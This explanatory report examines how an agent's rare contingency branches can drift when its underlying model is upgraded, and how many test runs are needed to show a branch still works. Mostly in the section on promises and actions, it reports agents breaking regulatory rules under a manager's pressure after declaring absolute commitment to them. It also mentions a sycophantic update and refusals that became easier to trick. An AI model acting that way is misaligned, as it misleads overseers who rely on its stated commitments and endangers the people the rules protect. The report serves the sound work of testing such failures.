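In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that models had much more trouble with exceptions. They gave models a written policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. At the easiest level, each rule applied independently. The next level added exceptions, which could waive a rule, and conditional rules, which could make one stricter. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level and 35.3% at the next.

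Exceptions made up about a fifth of the rules at that second level, but they were the largest source of errors for most models. Models commonly applied an exception too readily, relying on a phrase that resembled its condition and missing other parts of the conversation that showed it didn't apply. In ContextAdapt, the more common error was to miss an exception that did apply. This difference may arise because a ContextAdapt scenario tests one professional rule at a time, while a SafePyramid policy at this level contains about 29 rules, which gives a model many more chances to find a misleading match. The two patterns overlap somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues also say that models often fail to revise their first judgment when an exception applies.

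Both errors also appear in *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on written business procedures from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Some of these procedures are wide, with ten or more options at a single step, and others are long chains of steps. Claude Opus 4, with its reasoning mode on, answered 131 of the 397 tasks correctly. Another 227 answers had the right format but were wrong, and 151 of those involved taking a wrong branch or skipping a step. When an instruction gave a specific step priority over a general one, models often followed the general one. In the long procedures, they also moved ahead too early because they wrongly treated a precondition as met.

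These error rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Wang and colleagues chose inputs that had caused users trouble, and the models date from 2025. The procedures came from the 23 largest groups of tasks in a sample of 300,000 records, so they were some of the most common jobs the company gave its models. The models took wrong branches even in this routine work, which suggests that the difficulty has more to do with how rules interact than with how rarely they apply.

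None of these error rates measures drift, because a model's successor may make the same mistakes just as often.

### Do exceptions change more?

ContextAdapt tested 12 models, including some predecessors and successors, though it was not designed to compare versions. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, two generations of an open model from Google, averaged 95.9% and 95.8% in the main test. A second experiment varied the stakes in each situation, but never enough to change the professional rule. In scenarios where the correct action was to protect a patient's confidentiality, the score fell from 100% with Gemma 2 to 92.5% with Gemma 3 when the stakes were low, and from 73.8% to 30.0% when they were high.

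This is an example of a large change behind a stable average, and high-stakes situations are probably less common in practice than low-stakes ones. But the Llama models show the reverse pattern. In scenarios about honesty with patients, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 100% when the stakes were high, while the low-stakes score rose from 8.8% to 23.8% between the two versions. Each of these figures appears to rest on about 40 answers to variants of a single scenario, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat their comparisons between models as descriptive.

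In SafePyramid, Zhang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its settings, comparing GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort. Their scoring gave some credit for near misses. At very high effort, scores hardly changed when each rule stood alone, but they rose by 5.5 points when the policy included exceptions and conditional rules, and by 14.5 points when the same kinds of rules used unfamiliar, invented concepts. Since the settings are part of the executor, this shows that changing the executor can affect scores on complicated rules much more than on simple ones.

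The same benchmark also shows that a model's performance on simple rules may be a poor predictor of how it handles exceptions. At the easiest level, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 were nearly equal, finding exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% and 52.7% of cases. With exceptions and conditional rules added, they scored 35.3% and 19.3%. A company that compared them only on simple rules might have treated them as interchangeable. These models come from different developers, so the gap between two successive versions of one model may well be smaller.

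Neither result is about rarity. Exceptions are common in SafePyramid, where each second-level policy has five or six. The evidence suggests that complicated rules are more sensitive to a change of executor. Rare branches are often complicated, but they can also be very simple. For example, the rule "If the copy falls more than five minutes behind, stop" is simpler than much of what the agent does every day.

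A situation can also be rare for a company but common in a model's training data. The database company sees a long copying delay once a year, but engineers have written about such delays for decades, and a model's training data probably includes much of that writing. How often a trigger occurs in one company's work is therefore a poor guide to how much training a model has had on it.

It is plausible that rare cases drift more, but none of these studies measures whether they do. To test this directly, researchers could take situations whose frequency in real use is known, run two model versions many times on each, and check whether the success rate changed more for the rare situations than for the common ones. They would have to compare situations of similar difficulty, because otherwise an effect of difficulty could look like an effect of rarity. Xu and Wu's method could supply the repeated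 runs, but their exam questions have no natural frequency.

Uneven checking could also leave more drift in rare behaviors than in common ones in the versions customers use, even if training disturbs both equally. Developers will find many of the changes in common behaviors, and in the rare ones they test for, and can fix them before or soon after release. For example, OpenAI adjusted how the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw that the models had become easier to trick, although Mowshowitz describes this as only a partial fix. Changes that nobody looks for stay in the model. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days of releasing it. If the same update had also changed how the model handled a delayed database copy, the company that depended on that behavior might not have found out for a year or more.

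## Why can the same written branch run differently on a new model?

A new model can depart from a written branch at any of the four steps: noticing the evidence, judging the condition, choosing the action or completing it. The causes and fixes differ from step to step. For example, a model that seldom checks the delay needs a different correction from one that checks it often but decides that five minutes isn't long.

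The evidence on causes is patchy. Developers describe how their models' behavior has changed but rarely give figures. Researchers have measured the effect of replacing one model with another while keeping the instructions fixed, but mostly with models from different families. Others have examined the internals of small models as they apply a rule.

### How often the model looks

The agent in the database example calls a tool to find out how far the copy has fallen behind. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 tends to use tools less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and to reason more, which gives better results in most cases. But an agent can't work out the current delay by reasoning. If the plan is to "keep an eye on" the copy, with no set times for checking, a model that calls fewer tools may check less often and miss a short delay.

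Anthropic adds that higher effort settings substantially increase tool use in coding and search, so how closely the agent watches the copy may depend on a setting that the people who approved the plan never saw.

Habits can also change in one direction and then back. Opus 4.7 delegated to subagents less often than Opus 4.6, and Opus 5 then delegated more often. A team that made both upgrades would have seen both changes in its agent without changing the plan.

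Some model changes should make a branch's trigger easier to notice. Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, up from 1,568 for earlier Claude models, and GPT-5.5 keeps more image detail by default than its predecessors, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*. After either upgrade, an agent that reads the delay from a screenshot of a dashboard might misread fewer digits. Even a welcome change like this would still be drift.

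### Notes that an earlier model wrote

An agent that works for days can't fit everything it has seen into its input, so it often writes notes for itself. When the model changes, the new one inherits the old one's notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measured the effect of this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model wrote notes on 48 invented histories, then answered 160 questions about each history from its own notes and from the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have known them from training.

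Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes but 33.9% from Llama's. Llama answered 37.6% correctly from its own notes and 47.5% from Qwen's. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether inherited notes lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points on average across both directions. They found no such drop, because Qwen's large loss and Llama's large gain roughly canceled out.

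A company upgrading its agent would care more about what happens when the model changes but the notes stay the same. Moving an agent from Llama to Qwen with its old notes would have lowered its accuracy from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen did much better than Llama when each used its own notes. Moving an agent from Qwen to Llama with its old notes would have barely changed its accuracy, from 47.2% to 47.5%.

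Most of the lost accuracy came from evidence the writer left out of the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%. Goyal and Ray supplied the missing evidence at different stages and traced about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to the writing stage. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style didn't help. But Qwen did slightly worse than Llama when reading the same notes, which omissions can't explain, so the reader probably matters a little too.

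The two models were far more interchangeable when they filled in records with fixed fields. Switching which model wrote the records changed accuracy by about 0.1 points at most. This was a favorable case because Goyal and Ray had designed the fields around the kinds of events in their histories. An engineer's notes on a troubled database migration would be harder to fit into fixed fields.

They also tested the agent's text search, which people may forget can depend on a model. Many agents search stored text with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find similar passages. Moving all the stored text to a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but moving only half raised it by 5.0. The old and new lists had the same length, so mixing them produced no error message. If the database agent looked up its contingency branches in a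 library of procedures, a half-finished upgrade could keep it from finding the branch at all.

### Testing a condition and choosing an answer

Once a delay reading reaches the model, the model has to determine whether the delay is more than five minutes and then select an action based on the result. You can't tell from its final answer whether these are separate steps. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) investigated this inside three small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B.

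Thavarasa and Sukumar gave the models a simple rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called an internal state, to the next. Using a method called activation patching, they ran a model on two prompts, copied the internal state at one layer from the second run into the first, and checked whether the first run's answer changed.

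A true condition normally goes with the answer "dog", so a copied state that changes the answer could encode either the condition or the answer word. To separate them, the researchers also used a swapped rule, under which numbers greater than 5 give "cat". In the table, the first run always has the normal rule and a number greater than 5, so its own answer is "dog".

| Prompt that supplies the copied state | Condition there | Answer there | First run's answer if the state carries the condition | First run's answer if the state carries the word |
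|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, number not greater than 5 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number greater than 5 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number not greater than 5 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows distinguish the possibilities. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, states copied at layers 20 to 22 behaved as if they carried the condition. With the swapped rule and a number greater than 5, copying the state at these layers almost never changed the answer. At layer 23, the same kind of copy changed it 99% of the time, as it would if the state carried the word. The model apparently computed whether the condition held before it computed what to output.

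Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in six languages on all three models. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the condition stage met a strict standard they had set beforehand, and the other narrowly missed it. On Gemma 3 4B, the stage also appeared with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and with answer words closer to real policies, such as "block" and "allow".

They had less success finding a general mechanism for choosing the answer. They trained a method to find the part of the internal state that switches "dog" to "cat", and it worked perfectly on new questions with those two words. When they tried the same part of the state on a rule about "fox" and "owl", it switched the answer at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, it still worked at least 97% of the time when they translated the "dog" and "cat" rule into Tamil or Chinese but kept those two words in English.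 The part they found was therefore tied to the answer words, whatever the language of the rule.

The models could follow the rule with "fox" and "owl", and only the researchers' intervention method failed to carry over. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less reliable if someone changes "stop" to "halt" in its plan. It also used a toy rule and didn't compare model versions.

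It does support treating judging a condition and choosing an action as separate steps. If version B writes in its log that the delay exceeds five minutes, the engineers know it judged the condition correctly, but they still need to check what it did next.

### How far a rule reaches

A delay in minutes is an unusually clear condition. Plans also contain vaguer ones, such as "if the data looks inconsistent" or "if the input is invalid", where the model must decide what counts as inconsistent or invalid. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) studied such decisions by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to write short programs under written rules.

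Mitsui looked at tasks where a rule required the opposite of what the model would have done without it. There were 10 such tasks for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 for GPT-5.5, and each model attempted each task five times. Each model followed the rule in most runs on all but one of its tasks. In both exceptions, the rule required the program to raise an error for invalid input, and the model applied it in two of the five runs. In one case, it was unclear whether two lists of different lengths counted as invalid, and in the other, whether zero did. The model and instructions were the same in all five runs, which suggests that the model had no consistent interpretation of whether the rule applied.

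Variation between runs of the same version isn't drift. But a rule that one version applies in two runs out of five seems especially likely to change with the next version, because a small shift could make the model apply it nearly always or almost never. When Mitsui gave two models another pair of lists with different lengths, GPT-5.5 treated the mismatch as invalid every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually didn't. When Mitsui explicitly required the program to raise an error if the lengths differed, both models complied.

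The opposite error, applying a rule too widely, is harder to spot because it can make a model break a different instruction that is clear. Mitsui had another rule requiring programs to preserve the type of number they received, so that a function given 3.5 would return 29.75. Both models wrote programs that did this when they had only that rule. When they also had eleven others, both wrote programs that rejected 3.5 with an error, because they counted a number with a decimal point as a "type violation" under the rule about invalid input. Of those eleven rules, the invalid-input rule was the only one whose removal restored the right answer.

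Reading the rules side by side didn't expose the conflict. Mitsui asked each model five times which existing rules conflicted with the one about number types, and neither model ever named the rule about invalid input. Tests can also miss ambiguities. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests between them for short programs whose descriptions left one decision open, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that could distinguish the two readings.

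In the database example, a general instruction elsewhere in the prompt, such as "always finish a migration you have started", could have the same effect on the branch. Version A might treat the branch as an exception to that instruction, while version B might follow the instruction and continue the migration.

Such collisions may be uncommon. Mitsui added eleven unrelated rules to a set of tasks, and the rules damaged only 3 of 51 combinations of task and model. A single rule caused all the damage that Mitsui could trace. But the tasks were short, independent functions, and the instructions in a long agent plan have more chances to interfere with one another.

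### More literal readers

Developers have told customers that newer models interpret instructions differently. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 is more literal than Opus 4.6, particularly at low effort, and that it doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another on its own or infer requests that nobody made. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-5.5 as literal and thorough. The change began earlier, at least at Anthropic, which said in its advice on the Claude 4 models that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models might now have to ask for it.

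Suppose the engineers wrote the branch as "if the copy of the customer table falls more than five minutes behind, stop". Version A might also have stopped when the copy of the orders table fell that far behind, on the reasonable assumption that the engineers cared about both. Version B, which reads the instruction more literally, would continue. Neither model has malfunctioned, and the engineers may not have realized that they were relying on version A's assumption. Literal reading should make a carefully written branch more reliable, but it can expose cases that the instruction leaves out and an older model used to handle.

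Migration can also change the prompt's wording at the same time as the model. OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models, "not a drop-in replacement", and to start from the smallest prompt that does the job. It warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise or make answers mechanical, and it suggests removing step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

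OpenAI makes an exception for true invariants, such as safety rules and actions that should never happen, and the ban on retrying clearly qualifies. But whoever shortens the prompt has to recognize it as an invariant, and a branch that nobody has seen used for a year could easily look like clutter left over from an older model.

### What a model promises and what it does

The trigger for a contingency branch often comes when the agent is under pressure to continue. For example, the copy might fall behind at three in the morning when the move has to be finished by six, and a manager might ask whether the agent really has to stop. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps to its rules under this sort of pressure when a different model takes over, in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*.

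The researchers used three open models from different developers: GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They gave each model the same description of its role, which called rules non-negotiable, and the same "memory" of three occasions on which it had refused to cut corners. They then tested each model on 96 items from 12 regulated fields. Each item was a multiple-choice decision with known compliant answers, and most added urgency, a manager's demands or an argument that the rule didn't apply.

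In each run, the agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an option in the test situation, and finally answered again after its choice was challenged. A separate model judged how firmly the agent had committed itself and whether its final choice complied.

The researchers ran every item five times in each of four conditions: the normal setup, a fresh repeat of it, a version without the role description and memory, and a version with a note to the agent that its underlying model had changed but its values had not. Across three models, this came to 5,760 runs.

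| Model | Compliance in the normal setup | Difference on a fresh repeat (points) | Effect of the role description and memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | 0.8 | +5.8 |

Swapping Gemma for GLM changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and swapping Gemma for DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Kang and colleagues counted both differences as significant because their 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek was within the range of ordinary variation. Because compliance rates were above 90%, the two significant differences are large relative to the failure rate. An agent that moved from Gemma to GLM would have gone from breaking the rules in 2.9% of runs to 6.2%.

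In every run, each model first expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules, including in the runs where it later broke them. The engineers would therefore learn very little by asking version B whether it will stop when the copy falls behind. Kang and colleagues asked only a general question about policy and pressure, and they acknowledge that a more specific one might have distinguished between the models better.

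The role description and memory clearly changed only Gemma's compliance. Gemma was the most compliant of the three models with them, but would have been the least compliant, at 91.2%, without them. Teams often add text like this after seeing a model misbehave, and this result suggests it may have no effect on the next model. The note about the change of model had no significant effect on any of the three models.

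The differences between models are weaker evidence than they appear, because Kang and colleagues made several comparisons without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. A rough calculation from their published intervals suggests that correcting for the three swaps would leave the 3.3-point difference borderline, the 2.5-point difference no longer significant, and the 5.8-point effect on Gemma still clearly significant.

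The study also compared models from different families, so it doesn't show how much compliance would change between successive versions of one model. Its multiple-choice format removed some of the difficulty of real work, because it listed the compliant option and didn't require the agents to carry it out.

### Completing the action

A model that decides to switch back must still send a command the surrounding software can use. Anthropic lists several changes that could interfere with this. For example, Claude models from version 4.5 onward keep a line break at the end of text they pass to a tool, whereas Anthropic's systems previously removed it. A switch-back tool that looks for an exact database name could reject the name if a line break follows it.

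Trying to keep the old behavior can also cause a problem. A team that wants Opus 5 to respond as Opus 4.8 did can turn off its default reasoning, but Anthropic warns that Opus 5 then occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text. If this happened with a switch-back command, the command would appear in the log but would not have run.

Leaving the reasoning on carries a different risk, because the developer's limit on response length covers the reasoning as well as the visible text. A limit that suited Opus 4.8 could cut Opus 5 off partway through the branch, perhaps after the switch back and before the message to the engineer. Anthropic therefore advises developers to revisit the limit.

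Instructions that helped an old model can also make a new one perform worse. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, and Anthropic says that leaving old self-checking instructions in the prompt makes it check too much. OpenAI similarly warns that a higher effort setting can lead GPT-5.5 to overthink and run unnecessary searches when instructions conflict or don't make clear when to stop. If a branch is meant to protect customers from out-of-date records, a few extra minutes of checking could harm them.

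Most teams would quickly find faults like these in the tools they use every day, but the agent calls the switch-back tool only in the branch.

### The same version, served badly

Behavior can also change when the model has not. Willison (2025), citing Anthropic's account, reported that three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. The model names stayed the same during this period. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected poorer output.

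The effects depended on when and where a customer used the model. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On Google's cloud service, the same fault affected fewer than 1 request in 250,000 between August 27 and September 16. The third fault was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

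InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bugs' effects first looked like normal variation in performance, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problem. A provider with access to its own servers can mistake a fault for noise for several weeks, so a customer who sees a branch run once a year has little chance of recognizing one.

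A serving fault could also mislead the engineers comparing versions. If version B failed its first forced triggers during one, they might blame the new model for a server problem. Running version A at the same time would help but wouldn't settle the matter, because a fault can affect some models and not others. FAUN.dev lists a fix for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and a fix for the same kind of fault in Claude Opus 3 on September 12. Repeating the failed tests some weeks later, or through another cloud service, would give the engineers a better idea of whether the new model caused the failures.

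## How many test runs would show that a branch still works?

Suppose the engineers force the trigger for version B, and each time version B stops the move, switches back and pages the right person. No number of these passes proves that the branch will never fail, so the engineers have to choose a failure rate they can accept before they can work out how many passes they need.

### What a string of passes can rule out

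Let p be version B's probability of failure on demand. If the tests are independent and resemble live work, version B passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

By convention, testers ask for enough passes to bring this probability down to 5%, and then claim a bound of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which for small p is close to 3/p.

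| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures (95% confidence) | Passes needed, with no failures (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The company's 300 passes with version A therefore support a bound of 1%, and supporting the same bound for version B would take about 300 more.

Some recent AI evaluations that observe no errors report an upper limit on the error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes testing an automated evaluator on 20 components where there was nothing to find. The evaluator raised no false signals, and the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, under the heading "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". The researchers accepted this result because it was below the 20% tolerance they had set beforehand. They limit the claim to the kinds of component they sampled.

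*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, requires every one of k repeated runs of a test case to pass when the case tests a safety rule, because a prohibited action in one run out of five would still be a breach in live use. This is a good reason to reject an agent that fails once, but passing every run is a weak reason to accept one. With k = 5, a branch that fails one time in five would pass all its runs 33% of the time, and five passes support an upper bound of only 45% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

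A rule of no failures also rejects some good versions. If version B's true failure rate is a tenth of the limit, it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The engineers could allow for this by accepting one failure in 473 runs, which supports the same 1% bound. They have to choose the rule before they start, because a team that keeps starting over until it gets 299 passes in a row will eventually get them from a bad model. If they reword the branch after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier passes came from different instructions.

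### Testing whether version B is worse

The engineers might prefer to compare the two versions directly. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after a change, gives a standard formula for the number of runs each version needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two failure rates, z₁ depends on how often the team will accept a false alarm, and z₂ depends on how often it will accept missing a real difference.

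Suppose version A fails 1% of the time and version B 5%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the formula gives 282 runs of each version. A one-sided test for deterioration needs 222 of each. Fisher's exact test is stricter when failures are few, so it needs slightly more runs in both cases, roughly 330 of each version for the two-sided comparison.

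Ruling out a 5% failure rate for version B alone takes 59 passes, while comparing it with version A takes more than 560 runs in total. The comparison needs so many runs because both versions rarely fail. In 50 runs of each, the engineers would expect no failures or one from version A and two or three from version B, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Testing the new version against a failure limit takes fewer runs than comparing it with the old version, and is usually more relevant to an approval. Two versions can fail equally often and both be unacceptable, or version B can be measurably worse than version A and still be well within the limit. A comparison is more useful for deciding whether the new model caused a problem.

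Testing a single branch takes more runs than testing an agent on a whole benchmark, because there are no other tasks to average over. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power. Each of those runs covers many tasks, and averaging over them removes much of the noise.

### Why 50 runs can miss a tenfold increase in failures

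Suppose the engineers used Xu and Wu's method, with 50 runs per version and a 20-point threshold, and the branch went from working 99% of the time to 90%. Its failure rate would have risen tenfold, but its success rate would have dropped only nine points. To cross the threshold, the new version would need at least ten more failures than the old one in 50 runs, but the expected difference is four or five. The result would cross the threshold about 2% of the time. Otherwise, the method would class the branch as "practically equivalent" or "inconclusive".

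Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. Even with no threshold, Fisher's test on 50 runs of each version would detect this drop only about 27% of the time. When Xu and Wu reduced the threshold from 15 points to 10, the share of reliably regressed items didn't change in any of their nine comparisons, because 50 runs weren't enough to confirm the smaller drops. Detecting a fall from 99% to 90% takes about 97 runs of each version by Bhardwaj's formula.

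A team could run 50 tests of each version, find no significant difference, and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Bhardwaj guards against this with a third verdict, "inconclusive". An agent passes the regression test only if the difference is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a difference that mattered.

### Many branches and the cost of testing them

A real plan may have many contingency branches, and each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If the engineers compare the two versions on 20 branches, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95^20) even if nothing has changed. Bhardwaj recommends the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first that doesn't qualify. This keeps the overall risk at 5% but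 makes each change harder to detect. At the strictest threshold, the engineers would need about 536 runs of each version per branch, up from 282, to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%.

The chance of false reassurance also grows with the number of branches, and for an approval this is the more serious error. If all 20 branches failed 1% of the time and each got 299 tests, the chance that at least one would pass them all is about 64%. To be 95% confident that every branch fails less than 1% of the time, the engineers would need each branch to pass 597 tests without a failure, or almost 12,000 tests in total.

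The price of these tests varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run of a frontier agent, so 299 tests of one branch would cost roughly $1,500 to $4,500, and 12,000 runs would cost $60,000 to $180,000. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. A test that forces the trigger may also need to run only the last part of a database move, which would cost much less than running all of it.

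Stopping early can reduce the number of runs. In a sequential test, engineers update a score after every run and stop when it clearly favors one of two failure rates. Distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. (Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the underlying formula gives about 54.)

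Sequential testing saves few runs when the branch works. If the test must choose between failure rates of 0.1% and 1%, with a 5% risk of error either way, it needs 326 passes in a row to accept the lower rate, because a single pass is almost as likely at one rate as at the other. It can reject a bad version much faster, because two failures in roughly the first 180 runs are enough.

### Three hundred runs of how many situations?

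The formula (1 − p)^n assumes independent tests. If the engineers created one delay in one test database and reran it 300 times, they would learn mostly about that delay. Version B might handle that delay every time because the reading jumps from one minute to twenty, but still mishandle a reading that rises gradually past five.

A more realistic test set might have 12 different situations with 25 runs of each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

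design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per situation and ρ measures how alike the results within a situation are, from 0 (no more alike than any other runs) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 runs are worth about 88 independent ones and support a bound of 3.3%. If every situation always gave the same result, the 300 runs would be worth 12, and the bound would be 22%.

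According to the paper, using the effective sample size in this way is only a rough approximation, but more exact methods give a correction in the same direction. Clustering makes a test with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, so the simple bound is too optimistic.

Rates per prompt and rates per response are easily mixed up. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each, or 1,640 in total. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give 0.24%, but that would divide a number of prompts by a number of responses.

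*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, recommends starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem and computing intervals by resampling whole problems, "never by pooling runs". For a branch, this suggests testing many different delays a few times each rather than a few delays many times.

The engineers also can't assume that the same situations will be hard for versions A and B. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found that some scenarios were disproportionately harder for one model than for another. The effect was significant in all 22 combinations of subject area and measure, and explained 4% to 18% of the variation in scores. If the engineers had kept only the delays that version A once handled incorrectly, they might have dropped the one that version B gets wrong.

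### What is version A's record worth?

So far, version B has received no credit for version A's record, which seems wasteful because the two models probably have a lot in common. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much credit a replacement deserves. Their main example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which, like the database branch, is rarely triggered.

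Their method uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (the beliefs someone holds before the tests) with the test results. Normally, an assessor would have to supply a complete prior, giving a probability to every possible pair of failure rates for the old and new systems. Few people could justify that much detail, so Littlewood and colleagues ask for only two statements:

- The assessor is 99% sure that the old system's probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 1,000.
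- The assessor is sure to some degree, c, that the new system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than the old one's.

Many different priors fit these two statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the new system the highest expected failure rate. This rate is also the probability that the new system will fail the next time the trigger occurs.

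Before any tests, the worst case takes only simple arithmetic. Take c = 0.9. There is a 1% chance that the old system is worse than 1 in 1,000, and a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old. In the worst case these never happen together, so the chance that either happens is 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the new system is no worse than an old system that fails at most once in 1,000 demands, so its own failure rate is at most 0.001. In the 11%, the two statements put no limit on it at all, and it might fail every time. The worst-case expected failure rate is therefore

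0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.11089

or about 11%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the new system never works.

A single pass rules out a branch that always fails. The worst case is then a failure rate high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have passed every test so far. After 10 passes, the worst case puts the 11% of doubt on a failure rate of about 9.6%, because a system with that rate would still pass all 10 tests 37% of the time. Bayes' rule reduces the 11% to about 4%, and the expected failure rate falls to 0.5%. After 1,000 passes, the expected failure rate is about 0.1%.

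The table shows how the result depends on c. Littlewood and colleagues published the first two rows' figures for 10 and 1,000 passes, and the no-test figure for c = 0.9. The other figures follow from their formula.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse (c) | No tests | 10 passes | 300 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.51% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
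| 0.5 | 51% | 2.8% | 0.20% | 0.13% |

No number of passed tests can bring the worst-case failure rate below 0.1%. The assessor claimed only that the old system's failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000 and that the new system was no worse, so both could still fail at exactly that rate.

This limit matters for the database company, which knows much less about version A than the example assumes. Being 99% confident of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 4,603 passes. The company has 300, which support a bound of 1.5% at the same confidence level. If the engineers treat that bound as a 99% belief and set c at 0.9, the worst-case expected failure rate is 12% before testing and 1.9% after 10 passes, and it can never fall below 1.5%. Version A's record is therefore most useful for the first few tests of version B. Once version B has 299 passes, those passes alone support a tighter bound than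 this argument can.

Littlewood and colleagues can remove the floor if the assessor thinks the old system may be perfect. With a 50% belief in perfection and c still at 0.9, the worst case after 1,000 passes falls to 0.036%. That belief could be reasonable for the switch-back command, which is ordinary software, but it is hard to defend for a language model's decision to call the command. Salako and Zhao make a similar distinction in a related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). They say simple reactor protection software may have no faults, but they don't expect the machine learning in self-driving cars to be fault-free.

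### Why the old system's record is not a cautious prior

If engineers are certain that version B is no worse than version A, they could use their beliefs about A's failure rate as the prior for B, and then update on B's tests. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be too optimistic, even though it gives B no credit for being better than A.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that version A fails 0.1% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails half the time. If the engineers use this as the prior for version B, 10 passes almost rule out the higher failure rate, since a system that fails half the time would pass all 10 tests only about once in 1,000 attempts. The expected failure rate drops to 0.11%.

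Now suppose that version B fails 10% of the time in the bad case and otherwise matches version A. Version B is then certain to be no worse than version A, and it may be much better. But a system that fails 10% of the time passes all 10 tests about 35% of the time, so after the same 10 passes, the expected failure rate is 0.47%, more than four times as high. Making the bad case less severe also makes it harder to detect, which the shortcut ignores.

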